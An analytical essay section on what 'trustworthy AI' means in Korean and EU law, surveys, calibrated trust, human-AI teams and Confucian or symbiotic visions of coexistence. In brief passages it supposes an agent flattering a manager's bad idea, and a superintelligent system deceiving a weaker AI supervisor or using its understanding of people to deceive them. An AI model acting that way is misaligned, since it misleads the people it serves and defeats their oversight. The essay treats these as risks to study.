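American policy has used "trustworthy" in yet another way, to describe what people do with AI. The title of an executive order from October 2023 refers to the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use" of AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the order among the forerunners of South Korea's AI law. President Trump has since revoked the order.

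South Korea put trust in the name of its AI law, the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), available in translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The act's stated purpose is to protect human rights and dignity and improve the quality of life while strengthening national competitiveness, by setting essential rules for "the sound development of artificial intelligence (AI) and the establishment of trust". The state therefore aims to establish trust, presumably among the public, but the clause leaves open whether the AI will deserve it.

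The articles themselves are clearer. In the Ministry of Science and ICT's January 2026 version (2026), Article 29 concerns policies to create a "foundation for trust in AI", while Article 30 concerns support for verifying and certifying "safety and trustworthiness". Korean lawmakers therefore separated the conditions for public trust from a property that can be certified. English translations blur this distinction. TRT World (2026) translates the act's title as establishing a foundation for "trustworthiness", and the law firm Shin & Kim summarises the part about ethics and trustworthiness under the heading "AI Ethics and Reliability". The Korean word for trustworthiness is the word for trust with a suffix, and engineers also use it for reliability, so English readers may see trust, trustworthiness or reliability, depending on the translator.

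The act has applied since 22 January 2026. Companies whose systems may significantly affect life, safety or rights must tell users that a service uses AI and take suitable safety measures. These include systems for hiring, lending and providing health care, so a Korean hospital would at least have to check whether the act covers its purchasing agent. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* reports a grace period of at least a year before any fines, with investigations only in exceptional cases such as deaths or human rights violations. The duties may still change what firms do, but during the grace period the act's name is a poor guide to how much a product deserves trust.

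### Ethics washing

Thomas Metzinger, the member of the expert group who called "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense, also accused companies of "ethics washing". AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* explains that he means companies take part in ethical debate to postpone or prevent regulation, since the longer the debate goes on, the longer it takes for laws to disturb their business. In extracts from his 2019 article, published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Metzinger described the story of trustworthy AI as being about developing future markets, with ethics debates as "elegant public decorations" for an investment strategy.

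Metzinger had seen the process from inside, which gives his account some weight. He told Times Higher Education that the guidelines were "strongly industry-dominated". He later wrote with Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, that the group's few ethicists had been a fig leaf. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019) shared Metzinger's disappointment. The two had worked together on proposed passages that were left out. Both men had lost arguments over the text, so they were hardly neutral, but they did not overstate their case, and Metzinger still called the guidelines the best in the world on their subject.

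AlgorithmWatch reports one episode that does not fit the charge very well. The final text mentions long-term risks, such as artificial consciousness or superintelligence, only in a footnote, after two academic members threatened to leave the group if the document kept those concerns. One of them had recently been willing to advise Google on ethics, so company influence is possible, but many academics in 2019 sincerely thought such risks were far-fetched.

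The evidence also counts against the prediction of delay, at least in Europe. The Commission proposed a binding law two years after the guidelines appeared, and the EU passed it three years later. *Keep Trusting* says the guidelines inspired that proposal. A law might have come sooner without them, but nobody can show that. Metzinger's claim about markets has better support, since the White Paper and Article 1 both name uptake as a goal. A law can legitimately promote an industry while regulating it, but officials who must do both have a reason to call products trustworthy as soon as they can justify it.

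Metzinger also argued that good, robust AI lets an untrustworthy company behave unethically more effectively, and later laws have not addressed this problem. If the firm behind the hospital's agent takes secret commissions, every improvement in the agent's accuracy helps the firm steer the hospital's purchases. Requiring technical robustness therefore protects the hospital only if other rules govern the firm's conduct.

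### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

Laux and colleagues object to how the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act put trustworthiness into practice. The proposal banned uses of AI that create "unacceptable" risks. Before a high-risk system could be sold, it required developers to reduce the remaining risks to an acceptable level and put the system through a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements. The Commission presented this assessment as the way to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness", so a high-risk system would in effect count as trustworthy once its risks counted as acceptable.

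A test can measure a risk but cannot determine whether it is acceptable. If an agent gets one order in 2,000 wrong and the hospital places 20,000 orders a year, the hospital should expect ten wrong orders a year. Ten boxes of the wrong gloves are a nuisance, but ten wrong catheters could injure people, and the patients might disagree with the software firm about how much risk is acceptable. Under the proposal, the developer would usually decide. Laux and colleagues note that many developers of high-risk systems could choose internal checks over an outside auditor, and others have complained that this leaves the judgement to companies that want to sell the systems.

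They also argue that trustworthiness must be maintained over time through controls, communication and accountability, so it makes little sense to label a complex system trustworthy before anyone has used it. An agent that passed an assessment in March may behave differently after its developer updates the model in June. This criticism is a little unfair to the Act, which also requires developers to keep managing the risks of high-risk systems after selling them. But buyers may well take the label to mean that a system's trustworthiness is settled.

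Studies find that people who trust institutions also tend to accept risks more readily, but it is unclear which causes the other. This is a more awkward problem for a law meant to encourage adoption. If people accept a technology's risks because they trust the regulator, the Act can build trust in AI only if people already trust the Act and those who enforce it. If they trust the regulator because they already like the technology, their experience of AI will matter more than the wording of the law. Either way, an expert's finding that a risk is acceptable may not reassure the public.

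Openness may not reassure people either. Britain's requirement for annual reports to Parliament on animal experiments appears to have increased distrust of scientists and drug companies, according to work by O'Neill that Laux and colleagues cite. The reports may still have been a good idea. If they gave people accurate grounds for distrust, they brought trust closer to what the laboratories deserved, which would be a failure only if the aim was to increase trust.

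### Which humans?

"Human-centric", the other adjective in Article 1, is weak for a different reason, because nearly every system is centred on some human. The hospital's agent saves the purchasing manager time, supplies the patients and earns money for the software firm's owners. If a cheaper brand of catheter hurt patients more, the word would not settle whose interests came first.

A law intended to be human-centric can still overlook people, as the 2021 proposal did. Laux and colleagues observe that it defined roles for providers, users and distributors but none for the people about whom an AI system makes a decision. For example, a welfare office that runs a fraud detector could be a "user", but a family flagged by the detector had no role. The adopted Act improves on this by giving people a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions that affect them. Reinhardt found that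 the guidelines she read also seldom mention the working conditions of the people who produce AI systems. A human-centric policy should cover these workers too.

The word "human-centric" may do little harm in Article 1, because the same sentence also names health, safety and fundamental rights, which are more useful to a court. In a document that lists no such interests, the word commits its author to almost nothing.

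### The case for a shared word

Defenders of "trustworthy AI" can accept most of this and still keep the term. A law cannot order people to trust, but it can enforce trustworthiness, as the political scientist Russell Hardin pointed out, through contracts or audits backed by penalties. To do that, regulators, engineers and buyers need a common name for what they are trying to secure, so that they can write requirements under it that somebody can check. For instance, the expert group's assessment list asks developers whether they can measure if a system makes an unacceptable number of inaccurate predictions. A regulator could turn that question into a test with a pass mark.

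*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* defends the Act along these lines. It describes trustworthy AI as a kind of infrastructure, in which the law sorts systems by risk and gives people signs of trustworthiness. High-risk systems carry the CE mark, familiar in Europe from toys and kettles, to show that they conform to the Act, and regulators oversee the process behind the mark. Someone who cannot inspect a neural network can look for the mark instead. On this view, her attitude is more than reliance because an accountable system of people stands behind the mark.

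That fairly describes how strangers depend on each other in a modern economy, but it supports trust in the regulators and certifiers and does not show that the system itself can be trusted. The mark is also only as good as the requirements behind it. A test can show whether a kettle's switch works, but fairness has several competing measures, and an agent that keeps detailed records for transparency may expose patients' data. Reinhardt found that guidelines rarely discuss such conflicts. In her view, "trustworthiness" has become an umbrella term for everything people think good, which makes it hard for researchers to use.

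The shared word "trustworthy" is a useful heading, provided that the requirements under it are specific enough that a system could fail them. The requirements would work as well under a different heading, and Ryan would prefer "reliable AI". Freiman warns that people who call a system trustworthy may start to hold the system, rather than its makers, responsible for failures. But he expects the term to survive, and he is probably right, since laws, companies and research programmes already use it. Other philosophers do not object to the term. Some point out that people speak sensibly of trusting a guide dog or a prosthesis, and they want critics to stop opposing the whole project over a word.

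### What surveys can show

Governments that want more trust need to measure it, and they usually do so with polls. O'Neill thinks that such polls are bad guides. If someone asked whether you trust fishmongers, she says, you would probably reply "To do what?", and once you knew, you might trust some of them and not others. A question about trust in "AI" is worse, because the word covers spam filters, chatbots and the hospital's agent. A person who answers "somewhat" might trust all of them a little, or trust one completely and another not at all.

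More specific survey questions help. The Okta survey mentioned earlier asked people how likely they were to let an agent complete a purchase they hadn't reviewed, which at least specifies a task and the risk people would take. But the question leaves out the price and the product, and someone who would let an agent buy toothpaste may refuse to let it book a flight.

Even a perfectly worded question would measure only what people think. O'Neill argues in *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness* that findings about general attitudes are useful to those who want to influence people, such as political parties and advertisers, but offer little or no help to anyone deciding whether to trust. In *What ought we do?*, an interview for the Holberg Prize, she allowed that such polls have some point, but not as a way of finding out whether placing trust is a good idea. The Okta figures may therefore help a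 payments company estimate how many customers to expect, but they do not help a person decide whether to become one.

Differences between groups are just as hard to interpret. Early adopters in the Okta survey were twice as likely as consumers generally to accept a purchase without review. They may have used agents and found that they work, or they may have adopted them early because they already trusted new technology. Low trust is also hard to interpret. Laux and colleagues cite the philosopher Naomi Scheman, who argues that groups with a history of discrimination can reasonably distrust credentials that satisfy everybody else. A pollster who attributed their answers to ignorance would misjudge the evidence these groups have.

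To learn whether trust is warranted, a researcher would have to compare managers' answers with how the systems perform. Suppose 50 hospitals use an agent that gets 1 order in 2,000 wrong, and another 50 use an agent that gets 1 in 50 wrong. If 60% of managers in each group say they would drop the weekly review, their trust does not depend on the error rate. If 80% would drop it in the first group and 10% in the second, it probably does. Even then, the answers would be out of date as soon as a developer changed the model.

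## Collaboration and calibrated trust

A hospital can use an AI purchasing agent without collaborating with it, much as it uses a payroll program. Collaboration also requires that the parties share a goal, adjust to what the other does, and have some commitment to the joint task. These conditions come from the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on shared activity. Two nurses who lift a patient from a bed into a chair meet all three. Both want the patient in the chair, each matches the other's pace, and neither lets go if the patient turns out to be heavy.

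Current agents are best at adjusting. If the purchasing manager says the ward dislikes a brand of glove, the agent can drop it from the next order. The manager also learns to word her requests so that the agent handles them well. The agent steers towards cheap and suitable supplies, which may be enough for it to share her goal, depending on what counts as a goal. Agents fall short on commitment because, as with promises, the hospital can hold the firm to a commitment but not the agent. Working with an agent is therefore still closer to well-coordinated use than to what the two nurses do.

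### Cooperating with machines

People may lack commitment too. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) paired participants with either another person or an AI agent in one-off games. In their trust game, the first player could end the game at once, which gave each player 30 points, or pass the decision to the second player. The second player could then choose 70 points for each of them, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Each point was worth two cents, so the second player could gain an extra 60 cents by taking the 100 points. The researchers told participants whether they faced a person or an AI, and set the AI to cooperate as often as people had in the same position.

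Second players expected about as much cooperation from an AI as from a person (83% and 79%). But when the first player cooperated, 75% of second players cooperated in return with a person and only 34% with an AI. First players, who had no chance to exploit anyone, trusted the AI as readily as they trusted people. Participants did not seem to want to beat the AI just for the sake of beating it. In another game, where betraying a cooperative partner would have cost them money, 80% cooperated with the AI and 86% with a person, a difference that may be due to chance.

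Taking 60 cents from a program may harm nobody, so these participants were not necessarily behaving badly. Taking advantage of a program matters more when it acts for someone. A sales representative who would never cheat a hospital's purchasing officer might take advantage of the hospital's AI agent without qualms, and the hospital would pay more as a result.

The "machine penalty" depends on the setting. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes it as clearest in one-off games without communication, whereas hospitals and suppliers often deal with each other for years. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024), participants cooperated about as often with AI as with people (49% and 52%), but those who refused to cooperate were more often trying to exploit their partner when it was an AI. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found that a group's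 behaviour predicted cooperation and that labelling a partner as human or AI did not, at least when feedback was anonymous and covered only the group as a whole. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) cites experiments in which rewards and punishments reduced people's bias against partners they took for machines.

The same review also describes how people can behave dishonestly more easily through a machine, because it may carry out instructions that a human go-between would reject. A purchasing officer might refuse to tell a supplier about a rival offer that does not exist. If the agent sends the message without objecting, the hospital loses a check that a human colleague would have provided.

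People's treatment of machines also varies by country. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) ran two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with those of 604 Americans from the earlier work. In the trust game, 56% of Japanese second players repaid an AI's cooperation, against 34% of Americans. Across both games, participants who had exploited an AI reported average guilt of 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States, on a scale from 0 to 6.

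In their abstract, Karpus and colleagues describe the exploitation of machines as "absent in Japan", which is too strong. Japanese second players repaid people 66% of the time, ten percentage points more often than they repaid AI. With fewer than 100 players in each group, a real difference of that size could easily not be statistically significant. The evidence does show that the gap is smaller in Japan, but the reason is unclear. A popular explanation is that Japanese religious traditions allow objects to have souls, but Karpus and colleagues also cite a survey of 50 studies which found that people in Japan view robots less favourably than people in Western countries.

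### Calibrated trust

People who work with an agent also have to decide when to believe it. The usual advice is to match trust to what the system can do. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2023), a review of 1,156 articles, points to a 2004 paper by John Lee and Katrina See as a source of this advice. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how well the system performs the task at hand. Calibration does not seem to depend on having a trusting personality, since *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that in earlier studies people's general inclination to trust did not predict how much they relied on AI.

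A person can have a reasonable amount of trust overall and still trust the wrong answers. Suppose the hospital's agent judges whether each of 100 substitute products is suitable for the ward, and gets 80 right. Two managers, Ruth and Tom, each review all the verdicts and accept or reverse them. Ruth accepts 76 of the 80 right verdicts and reverses 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so she makes 86 correct decisions. She also accepts the other 10 wrong verdicts, which brings the total she accepts to 86. Tom accepts 86 verdicts too, but he picks them at random. On average, he accepts 68.8 of the right verdicts (86% of 80) and reverses 2.8 of the wrong ones (14% of 20), so he makes about 72 correct decisions.

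| Reviewer | Verdicts accepted | Right verdicts kept | Wrong verdicts reversed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 86 | 76 | 10 | 86 |
| Tom (on average) | 86 | 68.8 | 2.8 | about 72 |
| Someone who accepts everything | 100 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

A log of how often each manager accepts the agent's verdicts would show the same level of trust for Ruth and Tom. Yet Ruth improves on the agent, while Tom would have done better to accept every verdict. The number of correct decisions is the agent's 80, minus the correct verdicts a manager reverses, plus the wrong verdicts reversed. Reviewing therefore helps only if more than half of the reversals are correct. Ten of Ruth's 14 reversals were correct, compared with about three of Tom's.

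Tom needs to know which verdicts to doubt. Matching his acceptance rate to the agent's accuracy would not solve his problem. If he accepted 80% of the verdicts at random, he could expect only 68 correct decisions (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20).

The example counts all mistakes equally, which a hospital would not. Ruth might sensibly reject more catheters than gloves, even if some rejections are needless, because a bad catheter does more harm.

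### Trust in a contract

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) specify more precisely what people trust an AI system to do. They say a person trusts a model when she believes it will keep to a particular contract and accepts that she is vulnerable if it does not. The contract can be any expectation, such as that the model will not discriminate by race. They borrow the idea from Katherine Hawley's account of trust as reliance on a commitment, but they call a model trustworthy if it is capable of keeping to the contract, so it need not have promised anything.

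Jacovi and colleagues use a model that is right only half the time to illustrate the need to name the contract. Suppose the agent judges 50 gloves and 50 catheters, and is right about every glove and wrong about every catheter. It does no better overall than a coin flip, but a manager who knew the pattern could accept its verdicts on gloves, reverse those on catheters and make no mistakes. They conclude that people who say they trust a model to be correct need a way to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, which Ruth has, at least in part.

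Jacovi and colleagues call trust *warranted* when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Their example of unwarranted trust is a user who trusts a model because of its polished interface. Companies with large budgets tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so the user may well be right about the model. But if the company made the model worse and kept the interface, they would trust it as much as before. Trust in a trustworthy system can therefore be unwarranted, even if the system always performs as the user expects. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise allows that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

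This definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust, make the model better or worse, and measure their trust again. The more their trust changes, the more of it was warranted. But the participants must have something to lose. Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust requires risk, so asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure trust.

The experiment is harder to apply to trust that depends on other people's judgement, such as a hospital's trust in an agent that an inspector tests once a year. If an update makes the agent worse, the hospital will trust it less, but perhaps only months later. A hospital should therefore ask how quickly it would learn of such a change, as well as whether its trust has the right cause.

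### People and AI as teams

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared teams like Ruth and her agent with each partner working alone. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results are spread). But they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever partner was better alone, so if only performance mattered, the typical team should have left the job to that partner.

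When the AI was the stronger partner, teams scored 0.54 standard deviations below the AI alone, but when the person was stronger, teams scored 0.46 above the person alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe research that used similar AI advice for different tasks. When participants had to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. Since a review is either fake or genuine, people must have reversed four more of the AI's right answers than its wrong ones for every 100 reviews. When participants had to identify birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help.

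Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the difference between Ruth and Tom. It is also a problem for policies that rely on human review to catch mistakes, because it implies that people are worst at reviewing the systems that outperform them.

Most of those experiments used systems older than today's language models. The same three researchers have since published *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers. It also found that people with AI beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell short of the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because few researchers had tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. AI agents searched the literature and extracted the data,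 and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the analysis may contain errors. Still, the two analyses share almost no studies, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke.

The hospital still has reason to keep Ruth, because most experiments only score answers to a fixed set of questions, while she also handles questions nobody foresaw and answers for the decisions. But she may be more useful doing something other than second-guessing every verdict. In the 2026 analysis, teams whose members handled different parts of the task did better than other teams, whether measured against people alone or against the stronger partner. This is only a correlation, and the earlier analysis found just three experiments that divided the work in advance, but it suggests that the hospital could leave gloves to the agent and have a nurse choose the catheters.

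### Explanations and stated uncertainty

People who overrule AI badly might do better if they were told more about its answers, but the evidence is mixed. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to team performance. In the 2026 analysis, teams that received explanations showed larger gains over people alone.

The newer finding is weaker evidence for explanations than it looks. When an AI is better than a person at a task, anything that persuades her to accept more of its answers will raise her score, even if she can't tell the right ones from the wrong ones. Someone who would judge 60 of the 100 substitutes correctly on her own gets 80 right by accepting all of the AI's verdicts. To find out whether explanations improve calibration, researchers need to count the wrong answers that explanations help people reject and the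 right answers that explanations help them keep.

An explanation can also be accurate but useless to its reader. Jacovi and colleagues argue that it supports warranted trust only if the reader understands how the model reached its answer and already knows what good reasoning about the subject looks like. Tom, who knows nothing about catheters, would learn little from a faithful account of how the agent chose one. Experts have a different problem. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes earlier research in which people examined an AI's reasoning less closely when they agreed with its conclusion. If Ruth and the agent make the same mistake, she is unlikely to notice it in the explanation.

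An agent's statements of confidence can help even Tom, if they are accurate. Suppose the agent marks 75 of its verdicts as sure and gets 70 of them right, and marks the other 25 as unsure and gets 10 right. Tom could accept the sure verdicts, reverse the unsure ones and make 85 correct decisions without knowing anything about the products. Reversing the unsure verdicts helps only because most of them are wrong. If most were right, he would do better to accept them too, or pass them to a nurse.

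*Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, gives some support to this approach. Some participants who saw the sources of the AI's uncertainty said they used them to judge when to trust it less. But people who trusted the AI more were also more likely to follow its recommendations (a correlation of 0.43) and less likely to use the underlying evidence (−0.29). These correlations are modest and do not establish causation, though one participant's comment suggests that distrust led them to check the AI's claims: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

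### Healthy distrust

Paaßen and colleagues argue that distrust of AI is sometimes desirable, although many researchers treat it as an obstacle. *Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024), a review of 329 papers, described distrust as a barrier to the development and use of AI. Paaßen and colleagues define "healthy distrust" as a justified, careful or negative stance towards a particular use of AI in a particular social setting. It can be partly a feeling that something is not right. It can exist alongside trust, so they do not regard the two as opposites. For example, Ruth can trust the agent to compare glove prices and distrust its advice about a product it has never bought.

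Healthy distrust includes objections to a system's task or to whoever set it, as with the insurer's risk scores or an agent that earns its makers commissions. Calibration can miss these objections because it matches trust to how well the system does its task. A contract in Jacovi and colleagues' sense could require the agent to serve the hospital's interests, but someone would first have to suspect that it might not.

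Paaßen and colleagues also consider people who have no say in whether an institution uses AI. They adopt Niklas Luhmann's distinction between a risk, which people choose to take, and a danger, which comes from outside. The hospital takes a risk when it lets the agent order catheters, but a patient who receives one under anaesthetic faces a danger. She did not choose the agent, so in Luhmann's terms it makes no sense to ask her to trust it. She could still question how the hospital buys its supplies.

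Distrust has drawbacks, though. Paaßen and colleagues cite experiments in which distrustful people outperformed trusting ones in unusual situations, where routine strategies fail, but they also cite evidence that distrust leads people to reject correct information. If Tom made his 14 random reversals out of a vague suspicion of AI, his suspicion lost the hospital about eight correct decisions.

Healthy distrust therefore needs some basis. Paaßen and colleagues say that distrust always depends on trusting something else, as when a doctor doubts an AI's diagnosis because she trusts her own experience. They concede that many people lack the knowledge to form such doubts, and that others cannot act on their doubts because an employer or a welfare office requires them to use the system. They also accept that distrust can delay the benefits of AI, but think the record of discrimination and surveillance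 justifies the delay for many current uses.

The argument is right about cases where the people who run a system have different interests from the people it affects. It is weaker when someone is reluctant but has no specific concern. A nurse's unease about an AI purchasing agent is a good reason to run a trial. If the trial goes well and she cannot name another concern, the hospital has little reason to keep waiting.

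### Autonomy in steps

A hospital can give an agent more freedom gradually, as some programmers already do with theirs. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks its user to approve each action by default, but the user can switch this off. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder's article on a February 2026 Anthropic study, reports that new users let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions. According to a summary of the study on jc-aiwiki, the share is over 40% among people who have used the agent at least 750 times. They also interrupt it more often, at a rate of about 9%, compared with 5% for new users.

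Both increases fit a change in how people supervise, though they may look contradictory. A new user approves each step, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something seems wrong. An experienced user who steps in at the right moments is doing what Ruth does.

The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) quotes Anthropic as writing that the gradual shift suggested "a steady accumulation of trust". Anthropic added that some users might just be changing the default settings to suit their preferences. People who disliked the agent may also have quit long before their 750th session, which would make the experienced group look more trusting even if nobody's trust had grown. The percentages also don't measure how often the agent deserved the freedom it got.

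Anthropic believes its models could handle more autonomy than users give them, and calls the gap a "deployment overhang". It may be right about what the models can do, but it has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells them. A model that can do a task may also still do something its user would not have approved.

Developers also decide how much freedom a model should have. In its constitution for Claude, a document describing the values and conduct it wants from the model, Anthropic promises Claude more autonomy as trust grows. This is sensible, provided the trust comes from evidence about the model. Familiarity and commercial pressure could also make a company more comfortable with its own product.

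Habit can also increase users' reliance without any new evidence. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Someone who has clicked "approve" thousands of times may turn off the approval prompts because she is tired of them. Once she stops checking, she no longer collects evidence that might change her mind. Suppose 2% of the hospital agent's orders contain a mistake. If Ruth reviews 100 orders, she has an 87% chance of finding at least one mistake. If she reviews only five, the chance falls to about 10%. The agent will then seem to have stopped making mistakes, and she may decide to review even fewer orders.

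Habitual trust can be warranted. If Ruth stopped checking glove orders after years of good ones, and a few bad ones would make her start again, her trust passes the test that Jacovi and colleagues propose. But she may not know whether she would notice the bad ones, so the hospital should not base the decision to check orders on how comfortable she feels.

It could instead require evidence for each step. For example, it might let the agent order gloves without review only after staff had checked 300 orders in a row and found no mistakes. An agent that got 1% of orders wrong would have only about a 5% chance of passing that test. Staff should keep checking a random sample afterwards, and return to full review when the developer changes the model. Staff would have to restart the count before letting the agent order catheters without review.

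## Harmony, symbiosis and mutualism

Many writers use harmony, symbiosis or mutualism to describe what a good life alongside AI systems in general would look like. This is harder than deciding how far to trust one purchasing agent, which a hospital can do by counting the agent's mistakes. The idea of harmony comes mainly from Chinese philosophy, and the other two come from biology. Licklider borrowed the term symbiosis. Mutualism is a relationship between species that benefits both, like that of his fig tree and its insect.

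### Harmony and sameness

According to the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius and his followers, an admirable person harmonises with others without being the same as them, while a petty person is the same without harmonising. In the *Zuo Commentary*, an ancient Chinese chronicle, the ruler of Qi believes he is in harmony with a courtier who agrees with everything he says. His adviser Yan Ying uses soup to explain the difference. A cook balances fish against vinegar, salt and plums until the soup tastes right, but nobody would want water seasoned with more water. Likewise, he says, a good minister points out what is wrong with a plan the ruler likes, and what is right with one he dislikes.

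The philosopher Chenyang Li, in *The Confucian Philosophy of Harmony* (2014), describes harmony as a continuing process in which different parties adjust to each other, rather than as fitting into a fixed order. Harmony in this sense requires differences and allows some friction. It does not require equality, since in Yan Ying's example a minister may object but the ruler still rules.

Suppose the hospital's purchasing manager wants to switch to the cheapest catheter. One agent calls this an excellent idea. Another reminds her that the ward rejected the brand in March, but places the order if she insists. The first agent avoids an argument, but only the second behaves like the good minister. An AI that never disagrees therefore fails the Confucian test, even though people would rate it as pleasant to work with. An agent that objected to every order would also fail, just as too much vinegar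 spoils a soup.

Politicians can also use the word "harmony" to discourage disagreement. After China's leaders adopted "harmonious society" as a slogan in the 2000s, Chinese internet users joked that censors had "harmonised" the posts they deleted.

### Harmony in policy

An expert committee published China's national principles for AI governance in June 2019. The first principle is "harmony and friendliness" in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) and "Harmony and Human-friendly" in an English version from the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019). Under this principle, AI development should serve the common well-being of humanity, conform to human values, respect human rights, prevent abuse and promote "human-machine harmony". The committee did not explain what the machine would contribute to this harmony or which differences harmony should preserve, and another principle requires AI to be controllable.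 Harmony here seems to mean peaceful and beneficial relations with people in charge, a reasonable aim that "safe and useful" would have expressed just as well.

The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, released a month earlier, include one called "Harmony and Cooperation". It calls for cooperation between disciplines, organisations and regions, partly to avoid a "malicious AI race", so the harmony it seeks is between people and institutions. It also mentions a philosophy of "Optimizing Symbiosis" without defining it. Yi Zeng, the AI researcher who led the drafting, told reporters that he hoped organisations and countries would cooperate "to achieve harmony and optimal symbiosis", according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019). Nesta, a British innovation foundation, reports that he explained the phrase as a reference to the Chinese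 principle of harmony, by which all life forms evolve in harmony rather than competition. His explanation is closer to philosophy than the national principles are, but it leaves out the friction that Yan Ying valued.

*Ethical Principles and Guidelines for Digital Technology [Draft for Comments]* (2023) uses "harmony and symbiosis" in yet another sense, as a value that concerns life, the environment and ecosystems. Under this value, digital technology should support their harmony but is not a party to it.

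In slides for a talk, Zeng (2020) listed "Harmonious AI" separately from human-centred AI, the category in which he placed Stanford University and Japan. The human-centred label suits the Japanese government, whose *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* (2019) are based on human dignity, diversity and sustainability. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, a professional body, was more adventurous. The last article of its 2017 ethical guidelines for researchers requires AI to follow them too if it is to become a member, or something like a member, of society. The article is unusual in setting a condition for AI itself to meet, though it doesn't specify how anyone would check.

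UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) names "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies" as one of its four values. Under this value, AI should help connect people with each other and with nature, so here too its role is to support harmony among other parties.

Ubuntu, a southern African ethical tradition, also starts from relationships. It is often summarized as the idea that a person is a person through other persons. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz interprets it as an ethic of identifying with other people and caring about how their lives go. In *African Reasons Why AI Should Not Maximize Utility* (2021), he argues against AI systems that simply add up everyone's benefits, partly because people have special duties to their families. Under such an ethic, it matters how AI affects people's relationships with each other. If the purchasing agent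 gets every order right but the nurses no longer know anyone in the supply office, the hospital has lost relationships that an error rate doesn't measure.

### Changing people as well as machines

*Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives harmony a larger role. "Aligning" an AI system usually means making it act on human intentions and values. Zeng and colleagues think that this will not be enough for systems much more intelligent than people, and that people and AI systems will both have to change.

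Zeng and colleagues begin with the problem of supervision. People correct today's models by judging their answers, but they could not reliably judge the work of a far cleverer system. Some researchers propose that weaker AI systems should supervise stronger ones. Zeng and colleagues reply that the stronger system might deceive its supervisor, or see no reason to keep learning from it.

Zeng and colleagues propose an alternative with an external and an internal part. Externally, automated tools would detect, explain and correct differences between a system's values and people's, while people kept the final decision and set limits that the system must never cross. Internally, developers would try to build a system that cares about others. It would first need a sense of self, including awareness of the effects of its actions. It could then learn to infer what others believe and want, and to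 empathize with them. The researchers expect moral intuition and moral reasoning to develop from these abilities, as they think happened among social mammals. They want this work to start now, while people can still control AI, and compare it to teaching a child.

Each part is supposed to make up for a weakness in the other. A system that understands people well can use that understanding to deceive them, so it still needs supervision. A system with rules but no understanding of harm may follow them only superficially, and fail in situations nobody foresaw.

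People would then revise their own values together with the AI. Zeng and colleagues list principles for people, such as respecting an AI's privacy, and others for advanced AI, such as altruism and acceptance of constraints. A third set applies to both and includes mutual trust and respect for different kinds of intelligence. The researchers call the list "a very initial design" and intend it only for AI that has reached at least human-level general intelligence, so it would not apply to the hospital's agent.

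They argue that people must change because a superintelligence would have no good reason to keep conventional human values once people were no longer the most intelligent beings. An earlier document, *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023), predicted that people would probably lose that position. In another set of slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng adds that people will find it harder to adapt than AI will, because human minds evolve slowly.

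But being more intelligent than someone is not a reason to stop caring about them. A doctor does not owe her patients less because she is cleverer. Zeng and colleagues might answer that they are predicting what a superintelligence would do, but in that case people would need protection from it at least as much as they would need a new set of values.

The internal part also relies on the golden rule, that one should treat others as one would like to be treated. The rule works tolerably among people because they have similar needs. A program that did not mind if its operators paused it, copied it or erased a week of its memory would be a poor judge of how to treat a patient. It would have to imagine what the patient minds, so the internal part depends heavily on the empathy that Zeng and colleagues hope to build, which they say is still underdeveloped in current systems.

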